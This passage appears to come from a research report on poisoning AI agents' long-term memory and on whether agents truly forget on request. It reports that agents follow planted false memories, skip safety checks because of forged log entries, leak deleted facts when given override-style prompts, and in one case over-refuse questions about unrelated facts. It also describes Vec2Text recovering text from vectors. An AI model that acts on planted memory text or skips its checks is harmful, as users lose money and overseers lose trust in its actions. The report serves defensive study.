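False memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the user's job. The assistant could follow the false memory and still appear to do what the user asked. For example, the user may not notice if it books the right flight through the wrong provider.

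### The same attack on five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the same attack on different memory systems, including Memora, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. In the first session of each sequence, one tool result contained text planted by the attacker, who then did nothing more.

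The figures in the table are percentages. "Written" means that at least part of the planted text reached the memory. For the last column, a language model refined the planted text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Written | Returned for a later task | Acted on once returned | Acted on, all later tasks | Acted on, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
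| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Graphiti and Mem0 led to the same amount of harm with the original attack, although a test that measured only whether planted text was written to memory would rank Mem0 as clearly the safest of the five systems and the other four as equal. Mem0 often lost the planted text when it extracted facts from a session. Graphiti kept the text but seldom returned it, because its search looks up relations between items and not the full record of the session. In one banking run, Yang and colleagues found the planted text intact in the store but missing from the search results.

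In MemoryDojo, agents acted on a returned false memory much less often than the 60% to 89% in *Hidden in Memory*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the *Hidden in Memory* range covers requests chosen to be related to the false memory, while MemoryDojo counts every later task for which the system returned it, including many that gave the agent no occasion to use it. MemoryDojo's original planted text was also unrefined. After refinement, the share of returned memories that Letta acted on rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, although its search returned the planted text only slightly more often.

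The planted text also multiplied. When an agent acts on a false memory, the write step may save what the agent did, which can create another false memory. In A-MEM, about 40% of searches that returned planted material returned at least one of these later copies. The refined attack raised the share to 63%. Several records that agree can make a false preference look well established, even though they all come from the same web page.

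These agents began with empty memories, and the attack was weaker when the store already held a long history of genuine conversations.

### Effects that appear later

Testing an agent immediately after it reads a suspicious page may not reveal a problem. With Mem0, the refined attack changed what the agent did in 9.7% of the sessions in which it first read the planted text, but in 21.0% of later tasks. In all five systems, however, the unrefined attack had a stronger effect in the first session than on later tasks.

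An attack with a low success rate per task can still affect many users over time. With A-MEM and the unrefined attack, the agent acted on the false memory in 21.0% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.7% of the task sequences. With Letta, the figures were 15.3% and 16.7%, so the attack failed completely in most sequences and kept working in a few.

Yang and colleagues also ran longer sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed different kinds of work. The false memory's influence faded with time in four of the five systems, but in Letta it continued to affect around 15% of tasks, even more than 30 sessions after the attack. Letta always keeps its block of key facts in the context, so a false item in that block can influence the agent without being retrieved by a search.

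Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied the timing of attacks in 2,614 simulated sequences. In each, attackers used one of four methods: poisoning a chain of steps, rewriting a policy, planting a hidden trigger, or shifting the agent's behaviour gradually. According to the colleague's account, republished by Stuff, hidden triggers and gradual shifts could pass tests that judged each step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some agents behaved more suspiciously at first, then less so, before the attack took effect. The account supports testing agents over whole sequences, but it gives no success rates for the attacks.

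### When the agent can check

An agent that retrieves a false memory may still ignore it if it has better evidence. In one simulation, an attacking model learned to write false memories about a user's rent, pay and bank accounts for a finance assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The memory search returned the false memories in 96.5% of 600 trials, but the assistant gave the false value in only 8.8%. The rate was 10.7% when the assistant had no account records to consult and 6.8% when it could see some.

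In a smaller comparison, the assistant used a planted value in five of 18 answers when checking the account records was optional, and in one of 18 when it was required. The samples are too small to measure the benefit precisely. The assistant also ignored most false values when it had no account records, so the records can't fully explain why it ignored them. It could also have relied on the user profile in its prompt or the true facts still in its memory.

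Checking helps only with facts that someone else has recorded. The travel assistant can look up whether a flight exists or which airport serves Lyon, but it can't look up which booking provider the user prefers. Only she can confirm that, and the assistant has no reason to ask her when its memory already appears to hold her answer.

Another attack makes an agent treat a check as already done. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged entries in the logs where an agent records its earlier reasoning and decisions. The forged entries recorded that an earlier step had already validated the data, but gave no instructions. Later entries cited the earlier ones, so a few forgeries looked like a long record of safe practice.

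One target was an agent that is supposed to validate each batch of patient records before importing it into a database. The researchers ran each task with a clean memory and again with forged entries. They counted the attack as a success only if the agent was careful in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. The attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

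With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and the medical agent's to the evidence each agent had when making its decision. The question-answering agent had two passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, while the medical agent had only its log. The three agents also differed in other ways, so this explanation is likely but untested.

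The experiment assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory repeatedly and can label forgeries as the agent's own verified work. A compromised tool or a shared memory could allow this, but an ordinary web page could not do it so directly. The agents were also simulated and ran on older models. Agents keep logs to avoid repeating every check, so an agent that ignored them altogether would have to redo that work.

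### Demonstrations on real products

Memory poisoning works on products people use. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text ChatGPT read for a user could add entries to its persistent memory. A planted entry could then make the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker. He and his co-authors named the attack SpAIware. Karamchandani and colleagues report that OpenAI took more than two months to patch the vulnerability.

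In 2025, Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini. He planted an instruction for Gemini to save information only after the user gave an ordinary reply, which Gemini could then treat as the user's permission. This instruction fits Dash and colleagues' class of conditional commands. Cisco's researchers later demonstrated MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. They disclosed the flaw, which has since been fixed.

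Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so these are not typical success rates, but they show that the attacks can work outside a simulation. The tests measured only whether the assistant stored the memory, not whether it later acted on it.

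Dash and colleagues list the Gemini demonstration among "real-world incidents". A researcher carried out the attack on a real product, so it doesn't show that anyone has used the method against the public.

### Companies that plant recommendations

There is evidence that memory poisoning is already in use, mostly for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 organisations in 14 industries, according to Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026).

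Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction about what to remember. Unlike in the hotel page example, the instruction reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, so an assistant that treated every web page as untrusted could still follow it. Help Net Security also describes prompts hidden in documents and emails, and text that users are persuaded to paste in themselves.

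Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many altered an assistant's memory or misled a user. It says that how well the attempts worked varied between assistants and changed as developers added protections. A successful attempt could be hard to recognise. If an assistant recommends a clinic or an investment firm because of a button the user clicked weeks earlier, the answer looks like any other recommendation.

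Criminal use appears to be less common. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says attackers do not yet use the technique broadly (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). That is one practitioner's assessment. Victims may also not know they have anything to report, because a false memory can take effect weeks after the agent read the page it came from, and few agents keep a record that would connect the two.

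## Can a poisoned memory be blocked, found and undone?

A developer can try to stop a false memory when the agent stores it, when a search returns it, or when the agent acts on it. If that fails, someone has to find the record that caused the damage and remove it, along with anything the agent has since derived from it. Most tested defences stop the attacks they were designed for. They do worse against attackers who reword their text or plant many records, and some also discard genuine memories.

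### Restricting what the agent saves

The simplest defence is a narrow rule about what the agent may save. The travel assistant could save preferences only from messages the user typed, so text on a hotel page could never set her preferred booking provider. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules like this, partly because OpenClaw, the more cautious of the two agents they tested, stored planted items about half as often as Hermes.

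A strict rule also loses true information, such as a new departure time in an airline's email, and it wouldn't stop the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which arrive as the user's own message.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping outside text in a separate holding area. The software moves an item into trusted memory only as a structured entry with little authority over the agent. An airport code would fit this format, but a note about why the user dislikes an airline might not. The paper presents this loss as an acceptable tradeoff for safety.

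The assistant could also ask the user before it saves anything important. If it asked her to confirm the false provider as her preferred one, she would probably say no, because she never chose it. Confirmation works less well when people can't see what they are agreeing to. In MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code's memory, the developer approved installing a software package, a routine step, according to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. The harmful content then spread beyond that project.

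### Filters and false alarms

Another option is to let the agent save text from any source and run a detector over it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors on their memory poisoning attacks. In the table, "obvious" attacks contain commands or heavy repetition, and "plausible" ones look like ordinary facts, past successes or steps in a task. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | Clean items flagged |
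|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |

DataFilter flagged clean items more than twice as often as poisoned ones. PromptArmor, with a 70-billion-weight model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the plausible attacks. When the researchers adapted three of the detectors to memory poisoning, CommandSans's false-alarm rate fell to 8.7%, but none of the three caught more than 62% of attacks.

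Even a much better filter would produce mostly false alarms if poisoned writes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 writes, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones:

$$0.95\times 100 = 95 \qquad 0.02\times 99{,}900 = 1{,}998 \qquad \frac{95}{95+1{,}998} = 4.5\%$$

The filter flags 2,093 items, of which 95 are poisoned. A reviewer has to read about 22 flagged items for each poisoned one. If the software deletes them automatically, it loses 1,998 genuine memories and still misses five poisoned ones. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the filter would have to flag fewer than one genuine item in a thousand.

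Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain so much poison. Dash and colleagues' benchmark has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 clean examples. On that mixture, 98% of the same filter's alarms would be for real attacks.

### Trust scores

A filter can score each memory instead of simply accepting or rejecting it, which lets the developer choose how cautious to be. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all the staff. The attacker used MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary queries, to tell the agent that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, so that a doctor who asked about the first patient would get the second patient's record.

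The researchers first tested the attack without their filter, using 50 versions of the planted instruction on a single pair of patients. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%, respectively.

The genuine records seem to have helped in two ways. The agent's search retrieves the records whose text needs the fewest character changes to match the new question. A record that names only the first patient is usually a closer match than a poisoned one that names both, so the planted instruction reached GPT-4o mini much less often. Llama still received the planted instruction almost every time but apparently followed the genuine examples instead. Raising the number of records retrieved from three to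 ten weakened the protection, increasing the attack's success rate from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o mini and from 0% to 27% with Llama.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. That is likely true for a patient with a long history, but a new patient has no genuine records to compete with the false one. The same applies to the travel assistant's user if she has never named a preferred booking provider.

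The researchers then added a filter that scored each candidate memory from 0 to 1. The score depended on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer matched the known correct one. The filter also looked for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another, and it lowered the scores of memories as they aged. In each run, the same model served as both agent and judge.

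With GPT-4o mini, the filter considered 23 candidate memories, scored none above 0.4 and rejected them all. This kept out the poison, but the agent had no memory left to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82 memories, 54 were poisoned.

No threshold could have separated the genuine memories from the poisoned ones in the Gemini run, because the 28 genuine memories and the 54 poisoned ones all had the same score. A threshold chosen for one model also wouldn't have worked for the other. Keeping out the items that Gemini rejected required a threshold above 0.4, which would have excluded everything GPT-4o mini scored. Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a filter for confidence instead of security, since a well-worded false instruction can get a high score.

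The test also made filtering easier by providing an answer key, which few deployed agents have. The results count the memories the filter stored but don't show how many later answers the 54 poisoned ones would have spoiled.

Lowering the scores of old memories doesn't help much against MINJA. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the paper that introduced the attack, points out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks a question. It adds that attackers can get around separate memories for each user by disguising their identity.

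A score can work better when it targets one kind of forgery. Karamchandani and colleagues built a filter called SENTINEL to catch forged log entries that present a safety check as already done. One of its checks compares an entry's claims with the stored log, so an entry that cites 15 earlier runs looks suspicious if the log holds only four. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on the medical agent and from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent.

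The filter also rejected none of 326 genuine entries, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, or roughly 900 false alarms in 100,000 writes. A bigger weakness is that the researchers took the filter's list of suspicious phrases from their own attack's templates. When they reworded the attack to account for these phrases, the filter gave no significant protection.

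*MemPoison* (2026) points out that any filter that judges memories one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of them. One planted note might be that the user wants refundable fares, and another that only the false provider offers them. Each is believable alone, but together they lead the assistant to send her to the false provider.

### Comparing records at retrieval

When an agent searches its memory, the software has the user's question and the set of records that would reach the model together. It can rank the user's own statements above text from web pages, or hold the web text back, but only if each record has a source label that survives rewriting. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that a model's summary of poisoned text looks the same as a summary of genuine text, so a filter that checks only the content can't distinguish them. Its system signs each entry and records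 which earlier entries it came from.

The best-known method of comparing records is *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For each request, the search returns several related memories, normally four. The model reasons separately about what to do based on each memory, and the software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of linked items. The software then discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons", and if the agent's next plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

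Wei and colleagues tested it against AgentPoison, which plants invented examples that the agent retrieves when it encounters a trigger phrase. The table shows how often the attack succeeded from start to finish, and how accurately the agent handled ordinary requests. DPR and REALM are search methods.

| Agent | Model and search | Attack success: before → after (%) | Ordinary accuracy: before → after (%) |
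|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Medical records | Llama 8B, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
| Medical records | GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100 → 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Medical records | Llama 8B, REALM | 100 → 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 |
| Question answering | GPT-4o mini, DPR | 36.0 → 23.3 | 63.0 → 76.7 |
| Question answering | Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 66.0 |
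| Question answering | GPT-4o mini, REALM | 28.2 → 18.0 | 71.1 → 77.3 |
| Question answering | Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8 → 34.4 | 59.5 → 54.2 |

The A-MemGuard paper claims in its abstract to cut attack success by over 95%. Attack success did fall that much at the retrieval stage of the medical tests, from 100% to about 2% or less, but the end-to-end reductions were much smaller. Against MINJA, A-MemGuard reduced success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini. Its effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a loss of nearly 12 percentage points to a gain of 14.

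A-MemGuard worked better when more records were retrieved. In one medical setup, going from two records to eight cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 4%. A-MemGuard compares the records with each other, and a poisoned one is easier to spot in a larger group, as long as most of the group is genuine. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, where records were not compared this way, retrieving more of them helped the attacker.

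Karamchandani and colleagues broke that condition by planting so many forged entries that they became the majority, and their attack on the medical agent succeeded every time despite A-MemGuard. An attacker may not have to write all the forgeries, since an agent that acts on a false memory can save more copies of it. A single record can't be checked against others, so the version of A-MemGuard adapted for *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison when there is only one.

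Majority voting could also reject a true correction. When the user moves to Lyon, the assistant has one record of the new city and perhaps four old bookings from Leeds, so the Lyon record could be outvoted. A-MemGuard's tests on ordinary questions don't measure how often it would discard such a correction.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das examine metadata as well as content, reasoning that coordinated attacks leave traces there. For example, a burst of similar entries from a few accounts could reveal a false majority, but a single malicious line on a hotel page would leave no such pattern.

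### Limiting what a memory can do

If a false memory reaches the model, the software can still restrict the actions that depend on it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes tying each record's authority to its true origin, which trusted software tracks outside the model. Suppose the assistant reads the hotel page and notes in its own words that the user books through the false provider. The note looks like the assistant's own work, but it keeps the web page's low authority, so the assistant can't use it to decide where to send a payment. The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks how data of different trust levels mix.

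This defence depends on correctly identifying where each entry came from, even though it doesn't have to detect false content. When Karamchandani and colleagues labelled their forged entries as the agent's own verified work, SENTINEL's basic source check accepted them.

This kind of defence can also block genuine information from outside. If an airline emails a new booking reference, the assistant may need it to check the user in. The same paper criticises MemLineage for giving legitimate but untrusted information no way to affect an action. As a compromise, PerMIT, a system described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), requires confirmation of an exact value for a particular tool. The user could approve the booking reference for check-in without approving anything else in the email.

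The origin-based design comes with machine-checked proofs. Such a proof can establish that rewording a record never raises its authority, but only tests on ordinary tasks can show how many legitimate bookings the rules would block. Restricting tool calls can stop an assistant from paying the false provider but not from recommending it, and the user may then book there herself.

### Tracing a bad action to a record

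Poisoned memories often look harmless on their own. Suppose the assistant pays the false provider in August and the user complains. Anyone who reads her stored preferences will find the provider listed alongside her preferences for aisle seats and daytime flights, with nothing to mark it as false. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories.

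The session logs may not help much either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a poisoned memory looks like an ordinary write, using it later looks like an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both. The inspector has to compare sessions that may be months apart.

Instead of judging how a record looks, an inspector can test what it does. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, remove one record at a time, run the same request again and check whether the harm disappears:

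$$\text{influence}(m_i) = h(\text{original result}) - h(\text{result without } m_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the assistant used three records to make the payment, and only removing the provider preference stops the money from going to the wrong place, that record scores 1 and the other two score 0.

*DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example of why testing retrieved records by repeating the task is better than just reading them. In its airline-booking case, one record looked suspicious but was harmless, while a normal-looking one supplied the malicious payment address. But an inspector has to repeat the whole task once for each retrieved record, and would have to do so in a simulation, or the repeats might make the payment again.

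Testing records by removing them one at a time fails when more than one contains the poison. If two records each lead to the false provider, removing either one leaves the other, so the payment still goes wrong and both records score zero. MemAudit therefore also measures how strongly each record contradicts related memories, and ranks the records by a weighted combination of the two scores.

Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA attacks against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. With GPT-4o and a fifth of the memory poisoned, deleting the top-ranked records cut the attack's success rate against the question-answering agent from 70% to zero. When the same number of records were deleted at random, the rate was 74%. Ranking records by the replay score alone reduced it to 32%, and by the contradiction score alone to 46%.

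The method stopped working suddenly as the share of poisoned memory rose. When a quarter of the memory was poisoned, 60% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded after the audit, and when half was poisoned, 90% did. On the shopping agent, the audit stopped every attack when 15% of the memory was poisoned, but 87% succeeded at 24%. At these higher shares, the poisoned records agreed with one another, which weakened both measures.

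The perfect scores also depended on the weight given to each measure. Replay counted for 60% of the ranking, and when the researchers changed that to 40% or 80%, about 30% of the attacks on GPT-4o's question answering survived. The method therefore might not give the same result on a different memory. Tan and colleagues also measured recovery only on the questions and purchases under attack, so their results don't show how many useful memories the audit deleted.

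### Removing what came from it

Deleting the false preference doesn't remove what the assistant wrote while using it. By August, that may include a record of a booking with the provider, a summary that lists the provider as her usual choice, and a shared note for another agent that handles refunds. Any of these could put the provider back into the assistant's memory. Idan Habler of Cisco warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that a single poisoned item can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts).

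In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues separated the original poison from later copies by comparing snapshots of the memory. They knew what they had planted, but an operator who doesn't know would need provenance records, such as MemLineage's list of the earlier entries used to create each new one. The long-term memory survey describes a similar approach in Zep, which links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, Zep removes the dependent skills from search until they can be repaired.

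It isn't obvious how much such a record should include. Everything in the context can influence what the model writes, but listing all of it would link many unaffected notes to the hotel page. Listing only the items the model reports using would keep the record shorter, but it could miss some that influenced what the model wrote.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a more gradual approach called DREAM, which weakens suspicious records over time and reinforces ones that seem harmless. The paper reports that DREAM makes agents much more robust to attacks such as MINJA. Weakening a record is less drastic than deleting it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but a false record can still influence the agent while it fades.

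### Rolling back and replaying

An operator who can't find every copy can restore the whole memory from a snapshot, a version saved before the attack. If the assistant read the hotel page in June, restoring the snapshot from the end of May removes the false preference and everything made from it.

Rolling back to an earlier snapshot also removes every good memory saved since then. Suppose the assistant saved 600 items between June and August, and eight of them came from the false preference. Rolling back to June would discard 592 genuine memories to remove those eight. It would also restore the memory of the user's epilepsy, which she asked the assistant to forget in July. The operator also has to know when the attack happened. If the only evidence is a bad payment in August, a snapshot from July may look safe but already contain the poison.

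Replaying the clean writes can recover much of the loss. The operator loads the May snapshot, then applies the later writes in order, leaving out anything that came from the hotel page. Copying the saved items back is quick, but it also restores any note that the false preference influenced, unless the note's provenance shows that influence. Running the write step again on the original messages avoids this, but it requires a full archive and many model calls, and the model may not write the same notes the second time. The replay also has to include the July forget request, and the archive has to keep the messages it covers at least until the replay reaches the request.

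OWASP's Agent Memory Guard already offers snapshots and rollback, according to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a comparison by a company with a stake in the market. Evidence of how well rollback works is harder to find. Tan and colleagues suggest it for a memory with too much poison for their audit, but they didn't test it. A proper test would count the genuine memories lost as well as the poisoned copies removed, and check that information the user had deleted stayed deleted.

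Even a perfect rollback changes only the memory it is applied to. The false provider still has the user's money, and the refunds agent may have copied the shared note into its own memory.

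## When a user asks an agent to forget something, is it gone?

In July, the user asks the travel assistant to forget her medical condition. Her message doesn't contain the word "epilepsy" or point to any record. The assistant has to recognise the message as an instruction to delete, find every record it covers, and remove those records along with any summaries and notes made from them. It also has to keep her seat preference and her sister's birthday.

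Memory software can usually delete a record once someone identifies it. Agents do far worse when a user asks them in conversation to forget something. In a test of 135 such requests, no system fully met more than two.

### Testing requests made in conversation

Xie and colleagues built that test, BEMULA, from 50 conversations between a simulated user and a simulated assistant. The conversations range from 96 to 3,500 turns, and the users make six types of request.

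| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at an address, worked out from the move-in date |
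| An old value, replaced by a new one | 21 | A taste for Thai and Mexican restaurants, now changed to Italian |

Some of the requests avoid words such as "delete" and "forget", and nobody calls a delete function on the memory system's behalf.

BEMULA then tests the system with five kinds of question. In a control version of the conversation, where small talk replaces the forget request, the questions check whether the system can recall the targeted facts at all. In the version with the request, they cover the same facts again, three facts the user did not ask it to forget, and a new fact of the same kind that the user mentions later. The last kind of question tries to extract the deleted fact in five ways: asking indirectly, telling the system to act as an assistant with full access to the user's records, ordering it to ignore earlier deletion requests, guessing the value in a yes-or-no question,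 and asking it to combine related facts.

The control version keeps poor memory from being mistaken for successful forgetting. With Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, LangMem correctly answered only 21.9% of the questions about targeted facts when nobody had asked it to forget them. In a test without controls, most of the other 78.1% could have been counted as forgotten. LangMem's forgetting score on BEMULA was 14.7%.

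### Almost every request failed

LangMem did best, fully meeting two of the 135 requests (1.5%) when it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. SimpleMem, which compresses conversations into notes, fully met one request with the same model. The model also fully met one when it had the whole conversation in its context and no memory system. Every other combination of system and model fully met none.

The rule for passing is strict, because a request to delete one fact involves at least 11 questions and the system has to get them all right. If it had an independent 90% chance of getting each question right, it would pass an 11-question request only 31% of the time ($0.9^{11}\approx 0.31$). But the separate scores show that strictness is only part of the explanation. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for GPT-5.6 Luna first, then the one for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

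| System | Knew the facts (control) | Forgot on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in context | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
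| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

In most systems, a request to forget something left existing entries in the store unchanged. Plain retrieval can't delete messages. Mem0 has a delete step, but users' requests rarely triggered it. SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it, and LightMem merges and updates its notes offline, too late to act on a request during the conversation.

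Mem0's 8.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna overstates how well it deleted information. At least 13 of its 19 correct answers, out of 224, came from requests to replace an old value with a new one, which every system handled fairly well on the two stronger models. Mem0 satisfied none of the requests to forget a single fact. When it failed, it usually repeated the information it had been asked to forget word for word.

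A-MEM can't delete notes during a conversation either, but it does rewrite related notes, so a forget request sometimes overwrote the fact it was meant to remove. This is probably why A-MEM did better than the other systems that can't delete.

### Deleting too much, or just refusing to answer

LangMem can delete during a conversation, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it deleted too much, including a user's street address that no request had mentioned. By BEMULA's measure, it kept only 20.0% of unrelated facts. This is partly because it stored facts poorly to begin with, as it had only about half of the targeted facts in the control version. If it also stored about half of the unrelated facts, it kept about 40% of the ones it stored.

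With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem scored 74.0% on the same measure. The memory software was the same, so the model that interprets a request seems to have a large effect on how much gets deleted. LangMem also forgot less reliably in long conversations. With GPT-5.6 Luna, its success rate fell from 66.7% in the ten shortest conversations to 21.9% in the ten longest.

A model with the whole conversation in its context can't delete any of it. It can only follow an instruction not to mention something, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed that instruction too broadly. It failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of those failures it said it didn't have the information. This tendency to refuse also raised its forgetting score, the highest in the test.

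If the travel assistant says it has no information about the user's epilepsy, she can't tell a proper deletion from either of these failures. To find out, she would also have to ask about her seat preference and try other ways of getting the assistant to reveal her condition.

After a user replaces a fact, an agent can often still be made to reveal the old one. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% at resisting attempts to extract the old value. This does little harm if the user has simply moved from Leeds to Lyon, but the replacement has failed if she wants her old address gone because a former partner is looking for her.

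Xie and colleagues write that LangMem leaked the deleted fact in about two-thirds of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this overstates what they measured. They count an attack as resisted only if the same attack worked in the control version, so an attack that fails in both versions counts against the system even though nothing leaked. The true leak rate is probably lower.

The conversations are also synthetic, all generated by one process that used GPT-5.6 Luna. Real users might make vaguer requests, or mention a secret in ways that a simulated user wouldn't. BEMULA covers only conversational memory, but an agent with tools can also leave a fact in caches, logs and other companies' systems. A language model marked the answers, but a human annotator agreed with its marks on 98 of 100 answers.

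### Deleting a message but not its summary

Even when the software has identified exactly what to remove, it still has to delete every copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by planting random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories, as though the user had mentioned a private code. They then tried several ways of deleting the code and asked the agent for it again.

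Their Forgetting Residue Score measures what remains:

$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}}=\max_{t}\ \Pr(\text{secret recovered from records of type } t \text{ after deletion})$$

Here $t$ is either the original messages or the summaries made from them. Taking the larger value prevents a thorough deletion in one place from hiding a failure in the other.

When the software removed the code only from the original messages, the agent could still recover it in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o mini, using summaries that listed key facts about the user. Three other methods reduced recovery to zero: writing new summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every record, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker.

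The code appeared in 20% of the summaries whether or not the message was deleted, so the deletion didn't remove it from the other 80%. Most of the summaries had never included the code, because a model tends to drop random strings when it summarises a conversation.

Summarising is less likely to drop a fact such as epilepsy than an exact string. In the same experiments, it reduced the agents' recall of exact strings but barely affected their recall of facts that can be reworded. Deleting only the March message might therefore leave the user's condition in far more than 20% of summaries.

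The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and an exact-string search can't detect a paraphrase. If a summary turned "I have epilepsy" into "needs daytime flights for medical reasons", removing the word "epilepsy" would leave the summary unchanged. The zero scores show that software can remove a known string from every record it searches, which is much easier than removing a fact.

### Recovering text from its vector

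When Chen and colleagues deleted only the original text, they left the old vectors in place. They did not test whether anyone could recover the secret from those vectors, but other researchers have shown that it is possible.

Texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, so someone who has a stolen vector and access to the model that produced it can guess a text, compute the guess's vector and see how close it comes. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which automates the guessing. If $e$ is the stolen vector, $f$ the model that makes vectors and $x_k$ the current guess, a second trained model $g$ uses the difference between the vectors to produce a better guess:

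$$x_{k+1}=g\big(x_k,\ f(x_k),\ e\big)$$

In one example, the method recovered the original text perfectly after four rounds of correction. It also recovered patients' full names from the vectors of clinical notes.

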